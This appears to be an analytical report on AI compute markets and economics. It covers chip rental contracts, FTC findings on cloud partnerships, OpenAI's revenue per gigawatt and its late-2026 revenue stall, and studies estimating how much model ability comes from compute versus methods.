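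The market is split by type of customer, according to SemiAnalysis. AI laboratories dominate contracts of four to five years, which often cover 24,000 chips or more, while smaller AI companies usually sign for one to three years. In 2026, the large laboratories also started to rent in the smaller companies' part of the market. They renewed their old H100 contracts too, so much of the capacity that startups might have rented never came back onto the market.

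Large developers also get help paying for chips. Brady reports that Broadcom, which designs chips with OpenAI, was in talks to raise around $30 billion in debt so that OpenAI could buy the chips, after a similar $35 billion deal for Anthropic. By contrast, Arcee lost both its funding and its chips when its deal with a single partner collapsed.

Even a well-funded startup can find it hard to decide how much compute to buy. Instinct, a startup with a popular AI assistant, raised $1 billion in September 2026 at a valuation of $10 billion. Its chief executive, Noah Shinn, has said he has struggled with whether to buy enough compute for 100 million users before he has them. This is Amodei's dilemma on a smaller scale, except that Instinct competes with Meta. If Meta's assistant attracts fewer users than expected, Meta can use the chips for its advertising business. Instinct, in the same position,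 would still have to pay for chips it had no other use for.

The shortage also affects companies in India. Startups there told Rediff in November 2026 that they had money or free cloud credits but waited three to four months for chips, which could leave an entire engineering team stuck. Juspay, an established payments company, was waiting three to six months. Two years ago, most clients of the cloud provider Neysa wanted contracts of six to twelve months. Some now sign for at least three years to protect themselves from price rises and shortages, but many investors refuse to pay for such long commitments because AI models change quickly. Neysa's customers pay 50% to 70% more when they renew one-year H100 contracts, according to Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze*.

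Most of these companies are short of chips for running their own products or adapting existing models, which takes far fewer chips than training a frontier model. They can still buy access to a large developer's model by the token. If Musk is right that small blocks of compute are getting cheaper, startups should be among the first to benefit, though the long commitments could remain a problem even at a lower hourly price.

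### What competition authorities found

In January 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered five companies to provide information about three partnerships that supply large AI developers with compute: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The resulting staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), found that the cloud companies invested in the developers in exchange for shares, and that the developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their partner's cloud. The developers also received discounts on compute.

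One cloud company complained in an internal document that "scarce GPU resources are being disproportionately used by a few large customers" who received steep discounts, and that this encouraged hoarding. In 2023, a cloud company wrote that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed chips for short periods but couldn't commit to long contracts. These documents are better evidence than executives' public remarks because the companies wrote them for their own use. They also suggest that startups had the same problem in the 2023 shortage as in 2026.

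FTC staff worried that a cloud company that owns part of one developer might limit the compute it sells to that developer's rivals. They also worried that a contract might tie a developer to one cloud, making it harder for other clouds to win large customers and expand. The staff did not find that either had happened, and they did not judge whether anyone broke the law. The evidence from the companies in their report ends in September 2024.

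At least one of these ties has since loosened. In early 2025, Microsoft agreed that OpenAI could use other clouds when Microsoft didn't want the business, and OpenAI now rents from several of Microsoft's competitors. Google and Amazon supply Anthropic, which also rents from SpaceX. A cloud company that refused to serve a large developer would probably lose the sale to a competitor, so large developers have much more bargaining power than a startup looking for 120 chips.

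In August 2025, the law firm Troutman's *Cloud and Competition Policy* (2025) noted that the FTC's study had begun under the Biden administration and that its significance under President Trump was uncertain. In Britain, the Competition and Markets Authority decided in March 2025 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not qualify for a merger investigation, because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI. The decision did not address whether other developers can get enough compute.

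### Who pays which price

Discounts like those the FTC found matter because a competitive advantage depends on whether rivals can buy the same input on the same terms. A rent index can't show this because it tracks prices on new contracts, while most large developers use chips they rented or bought earlier.

Rental prices for similar chips can differ more than fourfold. SemiAnalysis says that 100 megawatts can run about 48,000 GB300 chips, so a gigawatt can run about 480,000. Dylan Patel estimates that renting a gigawatt costs $10 billion a year, which works out to about $2.40 per chip per hour. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel, in *Why compute might get 10x more expensive in coming years*, reports that Google is paying SpaceX about $900 million a month for 110,000 GB200s and GB300s, which works out to about $11 per chip per hour. He thinks large developers pay a premium in such deals because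 they need big, secure clusters to protect their models and customers' data.

Higher rents thus help developers with cheap long-term contracts, like the invented Developer A, and hurt those that need more capacity immediately. A shortage tends to favour established developers as a group, because newcomers have no old contracts to protect them. It doesn't necessarily favour the largest, since Google has an enormous stock of its own chips and was still paying about $11 an hour for more. Outsiders can't easily tell which developer benefits most, because companies rarely publish the price and expiry date of each contract. OpenAI may be among the better protected, because most of its compute is on five-year contracts. Any it signed at the low rents of October 2025 would stay cheap until 2030.

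## Company accounts: whether revenue follows compute

A developer gains from cheap compute only if customers pay for what it produces. Jensen Huang's slogan is "compute is revenue," and Sam Altman has called more compute the "literal key" to more revenue. OpenAI is the best company to test these claims on because, according to Epoch AI, no other leading developer has disclosed its power capacity over several years.

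### OpenAI's figures for 2023 to 2025

*A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026) gives OpenAI's capacity and run-rate revenue for three years and concludes that revenue "directly tracks available compute". The table also shows Epoch AI's median estimates of the same capacity in H100-equivalents, and revenue divided by each measure.

| End of year | Capacity (GW) | Run-rate revenue | Revenue per GW | H100-equivalents | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
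|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 0.2 | $2bn | $10bn | 103,000 | $19,400 |
| 2024 | 0.6 | $6bn | $10bn | 386,000 | $15,500 |
| 2025 | 1.9 | over $20bn | $10.5bn | 1.74 million | $11,500 |

Revenue per gigawatt looks steady, but rounding may account for some of that. The 2023 capacity, rounded to 0.2 gigawatts, could be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.25, which would put that year's revenue per gigawatt between $8 billion and $13 billion. Reuters' *OpenAI tops $25 billion in annualized revenue, The Information reports* (2026) gives a more exact revenue figure for the end of 2025, $21.4 billion, which raises revenue per gigawatt for 2025 to $11.3 billion.

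Revenue has followed computation much less closely than it has followed gigawatts of capacity. OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold in two years and its revenue tenfold, so revenue per H100-equivalent fell by about 40%. Huang argues that chips that produce more tokens per watt bring in more revenue per gigawatt. By Epoch AI's estimates, a gigawatt of OpenAI's capacity did about 1.8 times as much computation in 2025 as in 2023 but brought in only slightly more revenue. Lower prices, free users and research must have offset most of the gain.

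The comparison is harder because the capacity figures cover all of OpenAI's compute, including what it uses for research. Epoch AI reports that research took more than half of that compute in 2024, and that research and inference each took about half in 2025. If research took 60% in 2024, revenue per gigawatt of inference compute fell from $25 billion that year to about $21 billion in 2025.

By August 2026 Friar was emphasizing efficiency more. In *The full stack behind abundant intelligence*, Friar (2026) wrote that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had set a record on a coding benchmark while using 54% fewer output tokens than another leading model. At the same price per token, a customer would pay 54% less for output. As with Luna's price cut, OpenAI gains only if customers then order much more work, which Friar expects them to do.

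### Matching the dates

Revenue per gigawatt is easy to get wrong when revenue and capacity both triple every year, because the result depends on when capacity is measured. OpenAI took in $13.1 billion in 2025, according to The Daily Upside's *As Costs Mount OpenAI Touts Early Advertising Win*. That is $6.9 billion per gigawatt of capacity at the end of the year, or $21.8 billion per gigawatt at the start. The fair comparison is with average capacity during the year, which was about 1.25 gigawatts if it grew steadily. That gives $10.5 billion per gigawatt.

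Using announced capacity to calculate revenue per gigawatt causes larger errors. In April 2026, OpenAI said it had reached its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States years early, but that total includes capacity it had only contracted for. It had signed for 3 of the 10 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal years ahead*. Dividing February's run-rate revenue of $25 billion by 10 gigawatts would give $2.5 billion per gigawatt, a quarter of the true level.

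OpenAI's deal with Microsoft also makes its revenue per gigawatt harder to interpret. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), OpenAI's capacity figures probably leave out the compute that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers. But OpenAI received 20% of the revenue from those customers until the two companies renegotiated in April 2026, and it now receives none. OpenAI's revenue per gigawatt would therefore have dropped a little in 2026 even if its own business had not changed.

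### Why the two lines rise together

If OpenAI rented one more gigawatt whenever it expected another $10 billion in annual sales, its revenue per gigawatt would stay near $10 billion as long as its forecasts were good, even if extra compute did nothing to attract customers. Friar describes something close to this when she writes that revenue pays for the next round of compute and that OpenAI commits capital "against real demand signals". She also says she firmly believes that more compute would have brought faster growth in those years, but three pairs of compute and revenue figures can't confirm this.

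Compute can also increase sales by letting a developer serve customers it would otherwise turn away. A better model can increase both sales and compute, because it attracts customers and the investors who pay for data centres. Revenue should jump when new capacity opens if compute limits sales, but after a successful release if the model matters more.

OpenAI's revenue grew unevenly in 2026. At a Wall Street Journal event in November, Greg Brockman said that run-rate revenue had risen 70% in the third quarter. It ended the quarter at about $50 billion, so it must have started at about $29 billion. That means it had grown by less than 40% in the first half of the year.

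According to Exame's *Após semestre difícil, OpenAI vê receita anualizada crescer 70%, diz Brockman* (2026), Brockman credited OpenAI's revenue growth to its products. He singled out GPT-5.6 Sol and ChatGPT Work, an agent for longer tasks, both released on 9 July. He called the first two quarters difficult because OpenAI had hardly featured in discussions of coding tools. His emphasis on products is striking because he has also predicted that the laboratory with the most compute will win. OpenAI still needed enough computing capacity to serve the new customers.

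### Sales that cloud companies could not make

Cloud companies have said they could have sold more if they had had more computing capacity. Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, said in 2026 that Google's cloud revenue would have been higher if the company had been able to meet demand. Amy Hood, Microsoft's finance chief, told analysts in January 2026 that growth at Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, would have been above 40%, instead of 39%, if Azure had received all the GPUs that had come into service over the previous two quarters. Andy Jassy of Amazon said in early 2025 that Amazon's cloud business could have grown faster with fewer capacity limits.

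Executives can get into legal trouble for misleading investors on an earnings call, so these remarks deserve more weight than predictions on a podcast. They are good evidence that capacity limited cloud sales at the prices the companies were charging, but much weaker evidence of how much revenue the companies lost. Microsoft was using the GPUs Hood mentioned for its own products and research, so giving them to Azure would have left less computing power for that work. A customer who can't get chips may ask all three companies, and each will then count the same missed sale. Other customers wait, so the revenue arrives a few months late.

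These statements also can't show whether revenue follows compute for AI developers, because a cloud company sells compute itself. If OpenAI signs a long contract for a gigawatt at $10 billion a year, the cloud company's revenue rises by about that much once the site opens, whether or not OpenAI finds users for it. Revenue follows compute almost automatically for the cloud company and Nvidia as long as the customer can pay, while OpenAI bears the risk of having too few customers of its own.

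### Flat revenue in autumn 2026

That risk became visible at the end of 2026. OpenAI's run-rate revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier, according to a Wall Street Journal story cited in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026). The Journal's text, which Hindustan Times ran as *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), adds that this was nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook, so the outlook must have been about $62 billion.

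OpenAI's published capacity series stops at the end of 2025, so outsiders have to estimate how its compute changed during those two months. The Stargate site in Abilene was running at 0.6 gigawatts in the spring, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate where the US sites stand* (2026) projected that it would reach 1.2 gigawatts in the third quarter. If the site met that schedule, OpenAI had a good deal of new capacity by the start of October. Reuters' *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported that OpenAI's spending also surged in the second half of the year.

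OpenAI spent a reported $16.3 billion on cloud computing in 2025, or about $13 billion per gigawatt of average capacity, and committed about $50 billion for 2026. At the same price, $50 billion would buy an average of 3.8 gigawatts over the year. If capacity grew steadily from 1.9 gigawatts to reach that average, it would have risen about 13% over October and November. If higher rents made each gigawatt cost 50% more, the increase would have been about 8%. Capacity probably grew in those months while revenue did not, though deliveries are uneven and OpenAI could have received very little then.

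OpenAI was still adding to its future supply of compute after its sales had stopped growing. *TensorWave will supply OpenAI with 457MW of AMD-powered AI capacity* (Dina, 2026) reports that OpenAI signed a six-year deal in November for 457 megawatts of capacity based on AMD's chips. *Texas Clears the Way for OpenAI's 2.6 GW On-Site Gas Power Plant* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in the same weeks Texas approved a 2.6-gigawatt gas plant for Stargate Frontier, an OpenAI campus still under construction.

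Revenue may have stayed flat because OpenAI used the extra chips for research, or because customers bought more tokens at lower prices. In August, Benzinga's *OpenAI Annualized Revenue Tops $40 Billion Ahead of $1 Trillion IPO Push* reported that prices for leading American models had fallen by almost a quarter since mid-July. If OpenAI's average price fell another 10% in the autumn, the same revenue would come from 11% more tokens. Subscriptions further weaken the link between compute and revenue, since a subscriber who uses twice as much compute usually pays the same monthly fee. Advertising in ChatGPT, which has reached $3 billion in annualized revenue, depends more on users' attention than on compute.

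But OpenAI presumably knew its expected capacity and had some idea of future prices when it set its internal outlook. The Journal's sources attribute much of the shortfall to the weak reception of OpenAI's latest model, GPT-6.2, and say consumers and businesses did not raise their spending as expected. GPT-6, which users liked, had produced a surge in sales in September. The sources are anonymous and two months is a short time, but OpenAI seems to have run short of demand before it ran short of compute. This is a counterexample to Nvidia's statement in August that only compute was holding back the leading laboratories.

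Brockman changed OpenAI's priorities on 3 December, when he told staff to judge projects by their effect on near-term revenue. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) quotes his complaint that measures such as weekly users "require a second step to turn into revenue". Compute also needs a further step before it produces revenue.

### Why $70 billion became $50 billion

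November's $50 billion is lower than the figure most newspapers gave for OpenAI in September because the two count revenue differently, not because sales collapsed. On 29 September, Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported run-rate revenue of almost $70 billion. Nine days later, Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put it at $50 billion and said that the higher number had been an attempt to count revenue the way Anthropic does.

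Anthropic and OpenAI record some sales through cloud partners differently. Suppose a customer pays a cloud company $100 to use a model, and the cloud company keeps $30. Anthropic uses gross counting, so it would record $100 of revenue and a $30 expense. OpenAI uses net counting for some partner sales, and would record $70 of revenue. The developer keeps $70 either way. Accounting rules allow either method, depending largely on which company controls the relationship with the customer and is responsible for delivering the product.

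This probably doesn't explain the whole $20 billion. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026), switching to net counting would reduce Anthropic's revenue by 6% to 10%, but going from $50 billion to $70 billion is a 40% increase. To account for that difference, OpenAI would need to make far more of its sales through partners than Anthropic does, or keep a much smaller share of the revenue from those sales.

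Hindustan Times' *Why is OpenAI's annualized revenue $20 billion below earlier estimates?* reports a simpler explanation from the Financial Times. Investors had estimated OpenAI's run-rate revenue at $40 billion in August. When they learned that it had grown by about 70%, they applied that growth to their estimate and got $68 billion, the figure CNBC had published. But the 70% was growth since the start of July, so the August estimate already included part of it. Starting from about $29 billion in July gives the correct $50 billion. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026), a person familiar with the matter told CNBC that the $68 billion counted gross revenue from partnerships. Both explanations may be partly right, but the investors' mistake fits the figures very well.

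### What the revenue costs

OpenAI's revenue rose from $6.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026 to $10 billion in the third, while its adjusted operating loss rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI’s quarterly revenue reportedly hits $10bn as its losses grow* (Dina, 2026). Adding revenue and loss gives costs of $16.8 billion and $20.9 billion, so costs rose by $4.1 billion while revenue rose by $3.3 billion. The operating margin improved from −150% to −109% because the loss grew more slowly than revenue, but OpenAI still spent about two dollars for each dollar it received in the third quarter.

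OpenAI can lose this much money overall and still make a profit on serving customers. If half of its $16.3 billion cloud bill in 2025 went on inference, about $8 billion of compute supported $13.1 billion of revenue, or $1.60 of revenue per dollar of inference compute. That leaves some margin, though much less than the $3 in Dario Amodei's hypothetical example. The other half of the bill would have gone to research, and OpenAI also has to pay staff and other expenses. Whether the research spending was worthwhile depends on what later models earn, and GPT-6.2 has not yet brought faster growth.

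OpenAI is planning for growth to resume soon. It expects revenue to triple to $105 billion in 2027, compared with $50 billion if revenue stayed at its present rate. Even with that growth, it expects to use up $40 billion in cash next year, after $45 billion this year. It has also signed up for around $750 billion of computing by the end of the decade. Spread evenly over four years, that is almost $190 billion a year, nearly four times its present revenue.

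Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter, with a positive adjusted margin of 15%, although it had almost certainly started the year with less compute than OpenAI. OpenAI missed its autumn forecast by nearly 20%, and it lacked the margin that Amodei thinks a developer needs to survive such errors. It had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet at the end of September. If most of that is cash, it would cover about three years of losses at the expected rate. But in December OpenAI was struggling to raise another $20 billion, even after lowering its target valuation.

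## Statistical studies: how much of a model's ability comes from compute

About half of OpenAI's compute goes to research, which is worthwhile only if it leads to better models. Researchers at MIT concluded that training compute accounts for most of the performance of leading models. Anthropic, which knows how much compute its own models took, says better methods have mattered more in recent years.

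### The "Secret Sauce" study

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compare 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. For each model they have a score on MMLU-Pro, corrected for lucky guesses, and a figure for training compute. That figure comes from a standard approximation, six operations for every parameter and every token of training text:

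$$c = 6 \times N \times D$$

A model with 70 billion parameters ($N$) that trained on 2 trillion tokens ($D$) therefore used about 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP. The study then fits this equation to the data:

$$\ln\frac{y}{1-y} = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log_{10} c + \delta + \nu + \varepsilon$$

The left side is the score $y$ expressed as log-odds. Scores can't go above 100%, so each extra point is harder to gain near the top, and log-odds allow for that. On the right, $\beta_0$ is a constant and $\beta_c$ measures how much the score rises with compute. The term $\delta$ has one value for each of three periods, so it picks up methods that the whole field has learned. The term $\nu$ has one value for each developer and is the "secret sauce" of the title, which could be private data, special techniques or good engineering. The term $\varepsilon$ is the remainder, which is specific to each model.

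The estimate of $\beta_c$ is 0.789. Twice the compute would therefore raise a score of 80% to 83.5%, and ten times the compute would raise it to about 90%. Dividing another effect by $\beta_c$ converts it into an equivalent amount of compute. Models from the last period, for instance, have a $\delta$ of 0.692 relative to those from the first:

$$M = 10^{0.692/0.789} \approx 7.5$$

In other words, a developer in early 2023 would have needed 7.5 times as much compute to match a typical model of late 2024. The table lists the other effects, converted in the same way, next to the differences in compute itself.

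| Comparison | Difference in compute, or its equivalent |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek and small developers | 2.3-fold |
| Last period and first period | 7.5-fold |
| One developer's more and less efficient models (90th and 10th percentiles) | 41-fold |
| The most efficient developers and small developers | about 61-fold |
| Actual compute of models at the 95th and 5th percentiles | 1,321-fold |
| Actual compute of the top models of the last and first periods | about 5,000-fold |

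Compute explains only 32% of the variation in scores across all 809 models, and 45% among models from major developers. Developer effects explain 14% to 34%, depending on which models the calculation includes, and shared progress explains 3% to 10%. The remaining 32% to 47% is specific to individual models, perhaps because developers specialised them differently or because some training runs turn out better than others.

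The higher figure for compute, 80% to 90%, applies to the best models. The top model in the study's first period was Meta's Llama 2 70B, which scored 30.2%, and the top model in the last was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which scored 84.6%. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of Llama's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute. These percentages depend on the amount of compute chosen as a starting point, because a logarithm has no natural zero, so the change between the two models is easier to interpret. The log-odds of the top score rose by 2.5. Greater compute added 2.9, shared progress 0.7 and the move from Meta to OpenAI 0.3, while effects specific to the individual models subtracted 1.3. GPT-4.5 scored lower than the study's model would predict for an OpenAI model with that much compute.

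The study's two answers are consistent because a factor explains more when it varies more. Age explains little of the difference in height within a school class, but nearly all of the difference between a toddler and an adult. The two top models differed 5,000-fold in compute, so hardly anything else could have mattered as much.

Methods matter most for small models. The study tracks the smallest model from a major developer that could score at least 15%. The compute needed to reach that score fell 50-fold, from 10^23.1 FLOP for Google's Flan UL2 to 10^21.4 FLOP for Nvidia's Minitron 4B. Shared progress and developers' own techniques contributed about equally to the drop. With small developers included, the compute needed fell about 8,000-fold.

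Some of that efficiency, however, depends on other models. Nvidia made Minitron 4B by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and retraining what was left, and the figure of 10^21.4 FLOP is far too small to include the larger model's training. Microsoft's small Phi models were trained partly on text written by OpenAI's models. Mertens and colleagues reasonably count such "teacher models" as part of the secret sauce, but a developer can use this technique only after someone has trained the teacher.

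### Rivals in the same year

Mertens and colleagues infer that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without superior access to compute. But the 5,000-fold increase happened over time, and rivals increased their compute too, so the gap between leading developers in any one year is far smaller. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had about 70% as much compute as OpenAI, measured by power. If OpenAI's training runs had been larger in the same proportion, the equation implies that OpenAI would score about 82% on a test where Anthropic scored 80%. By comparison, moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of efficiency among one developer's models would raise a score of 80% to 93%.

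A two-point lead may still be valuable, and a developer with a hundredth of the leader's compute would have great difficulty keeping up at the frontier. The study therefore supports the view that developers need a lot of compute to compete at all much more strongly than it supports Greg Brockman's view that the laboratory with the most compute will win.

It also provides little evidence about which frontier developer has the best methods. The large, precisely estimated developer effects are for Microsoft and Nvidia, whose models in the data are mostly small. OpenAI's estimated effect is about tenfold relative to small developers, Anthropic's about ninefold and xAI's about 13-fold, but each has a standard error almost as large as the estimate. OpenAI's 95% confidence interval runs from well below one, which would be a disadvantage, to more than 500-fold.

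### How much depends on Llama 2

The frontier result depends heavily on the choice of Llama 2 70B as the starting point. Llama 2 was the best model of its period in the study's data, but when Meta released it in July 2023, OpenAI's considerably better GPT-4 had already been out for four months. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier models grows fivefold a year. At that rate, it would have risen only 13-fold in the 19 months between Llama 2 and GPT-4.5. The study's 5,000-fold increase mostly reflects a switch from a moderately sized open model to one of the largest models anyone had trained.

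GPT-4.5's compute is uncertain because OpenAI has not published it and the study relies on estimated parameter and token counts from the website LifeArchitect.ai. These imply about 4 × 10^27 FLOP, eight times Epoch AI's figure for Grok 4, a later model. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge this problem and repeat the analysis without the 16 models whose data came from that site. Compute still dominates, but this analysis excludes important closed models, so it can't show how much compute mattered for them.

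The effect of compute may also vary with model size. When the study includes only the larger half of major developers' models, $\beta_c$ falls from 0.789 to 0.467. The table below shows the contributions in log-odds, recalculated under each of these changes.

| Assumption | Growth in compute | From compute | From shared progress | Compute's share of the two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the study | 5,000-fold | 2.9 | 0.7 | 81% |
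| GPT-4.5 used a tenth as much compute | 500-fold | 2.1 | 0.7 | 75% |
| $\beta_c$ from larger models only | 5,000-fold | 1.7 | 0.8 | 68% |
| Compute grew fivefold a year | 13-fold | 0.9 | 0.7 | 56% |

Compute has the largest share in every row, but only by a small margin in the last. That row probably best describes the frontier between 2023 and early 2025, since it doesn't depend on Llama 2 or on a guess about GPT-4.5. It leaves out developers' private methods, and including them would reduce compute's share further.

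### How fast methods improve

The study's 7.5-fold gain from shared progress came over about 19 months, from the middle of the first period to the middle of the last, or about 3.5-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) found a higher rate, about sixfold a year, using a broader measure of ability.

Their problem was that tests wear out. A test that is hard enough for today's models gives every old model a score near zero, and a test that suited the old models is too easy now. They therefore combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests, and assumed that a model's score depends on the difference between its ability $C_m$ and the test's difficulty $D_b$:

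$$\text{score} = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

Here $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve between 0% and 100%, and $\alpha_b$ sets how steeply scores on that test rise with ability. A model whose ability equals the test's difficulty scores 50%. Because many models took several of the same tests, the method can place all of them on one scale, even pairs that have no test in common. Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version called the Epoch Capabilities Index. Reducing ability to a single number hides specialisation. For example, Claude models did better on a coding test than the method predicted and worse on one that involved images.

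Other estimates measure how quickly followers can reproduce an existing ability. Aaron Scher, in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), tracked the least compute any model needed to reach a given level of ability, and found that it fell 16- to 60-fold a year. Depending on which of these rates holds, a developer with a tenth of the leader's training compute would need very different lengths of time to match the leader's current model.

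| Estimate | Efficiency gain a year | Time to match the present leader |
|---|---|---|
| Mertens and colleagues, converted to a yearly rate | 3.5-fold | 22 months |
| Ho and colleagues | 6-fold | 15 months |
| Scher, low | 16-fold | 10 months |
| Scher, high | 60-fold | 7 months |

The MIT rate describes a typical model, while Scher's rates describe the most efficient model at each level, which may have learned from a larger one. Scher's rates therefore better indicate how long a lead in a particular ability lasts, and the lower rates better indicate how fast the leaders themselves can advance. The "meek models" calculation assumed a rate of 2.8-fold a year, and with a sixfold rate the big spender's lead would peak after 2.4 years instead of 3.3.

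All of these rates are based on the assumption that an improvement in methods is equivalent to multiplying everyone's compute by the same factor. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach and another group of colleagues found that this is often wrong. Earlier work implied that training had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When they removed individual innovations from small models, the ones they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in total. Most of the rest of the gain they could explain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the transformer, which saves little compute at small scale but a great deal at large scale.

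The MIT data offer weak evidence of the same pattern. Shared progress was worth less than twofold among the smaller half of major developers' models and about 50-fold among the larger half, but each estimate comes from only 61 models and has a wide margin of error. If new methods really work better at scale, a large developer gets more out of the same published idea than a small one does, so new methods don't simply help small developers catch up. The division of progress into "compute" and "algorithms" also becomes partly arbitrary, because the gain comes from having both.

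### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed

In late 2026, the developers themselves published some of the data that outside studies had lacked. On 22 November, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, gave the pretraining loss of OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and he proposed loss as a common measure that developers could use to limit how fast AI advances. The loss is an average over all $T$ tokens in a text that the model did not see in training, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next:

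$$L = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t$$

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. With natural logarithms, those figures mean the models typically gave the right token a probability of 37% and 40%, respectively. At a loss of about 0.76, or a probability of 47%, an OpenAI model began to solve open mathematics problems that had occupied researchers for years. Loss depends on the test text and how software splits it into tokens, so these numbers aren't comparable with those in the "meek models" calculation.

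The blogger thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, apart from the unusually large GPT-4.5. OpenAI's models improved enormously in that time, so nearly all of the improvement must have come from what happened after pretraining. Loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and fell steeply in 2026. OpenAI attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to AI automating the work.

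OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and thezvi notes that the figures in the series may not correct for this. OpenAI also admits that it had little suitable test text. Microsoft could compare its model directly with OpenAI's because it splits text the same way and had permission to use the same test. Its MAI-2 Base model has a loss of 0.819, close to that of the model underlying OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Another company can evidently reach OpenAI's level of pretraining within months, though Microsoft's close ties to OpenAI make it an unusual competitor.

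Anthropic replied on 4 December with a paper by Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) includes the company's loss curve. Kaplan wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and that public estimates had typically been too high. He also wrote that algorithmic progress has accounted for most of the growth in models' abilities in recent years, although compute remains "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

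*backslashN's Shortform* (2026) reports a clarification by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish that the under-10^26 figure includes reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. The figure covers most models but not all. A reply to that post argues that Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have used more compute. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), Anthropic also has three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and the last is considerably more capable than anything it has released. The figure doesn't cover these three models.

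A training run of 10^26 FLOP would occupy about 39,000 H100s for 100 days at 30% of their peak speed, or roughly 2% of the computing capacity Epoch AI estimates OpenAI had at the end of 2025. Many companies could pay the few hundred million dollars such a run costs, but very few have a model as good as Claude, so something other than the compute for the final training run must be holding them back.

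Kaplan's claim partly suits Anthropic, which has had less compute than OpenAI and would like investors to think that its methods make up the difference. McCandlish says Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than its peers, though he concedes that it cannot see their data. But publishing the figures also has drawbacks for Anthropic, because competitors learn what is possible and the case for rules that would cover more of its own models becomes stronger.

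Anthropic has been less open about the methods behind these gains. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's internal data and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. McCandlish refused to say exactly what was causing the speedup, because doing so "risks handing out a road map for others to go faster", according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

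### Equal loss, unequal ability

Kaplan's best evidence that pretraining explains only part of a model's ability is a comparison of loss with ability, which he measures with Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* gives the figures for four OpenAI models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
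| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 predict text equally well, but o1 is far more capable. It is a reasoning model, trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four, but both reasoning models are more capable. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but their scores rose from 130 to 133 and then 140.

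Ho and colleagues had put the OpenAI models in the same order a year earlier, scoring GPT-4o at 1.77, GPT-4.5 at 2.09, o1 at 2.28 and o3 at 2.51. The ranking was therefore not invented for Kaplan's argument, though the earlier scores aren't fully independent confirmation because Anthropic's index uses a similar method.

The comparison can't separate methods from compute. Reinforcement learning also takes compute, which pretraining loss doesn't reflect, so some of o3's improvement over o1 could have come from more reinforcement learning with much the same method. Reasoning models also generate many more tokens for each answer, so part of their ability comes from compute that the developer uses for inference. A developer with little inference capacity might therefore be able to train a good reasoning model but not offer it to many customers.

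### Why the MIT study and Kaplan disagree

The MIT data end in March 2025 and exclude ten reasoning models, including o1, because only their developers know how much compute these models use when they answer. The exclusion is reasonable, but it removes the models that improved most without a comparable fall in pretraining loss, and it leaves GPT-4.5 at the top. Mertens and colleagues report that when the ten models are included, scale accounts for less of the progress at the frontier but is still the largest factor.

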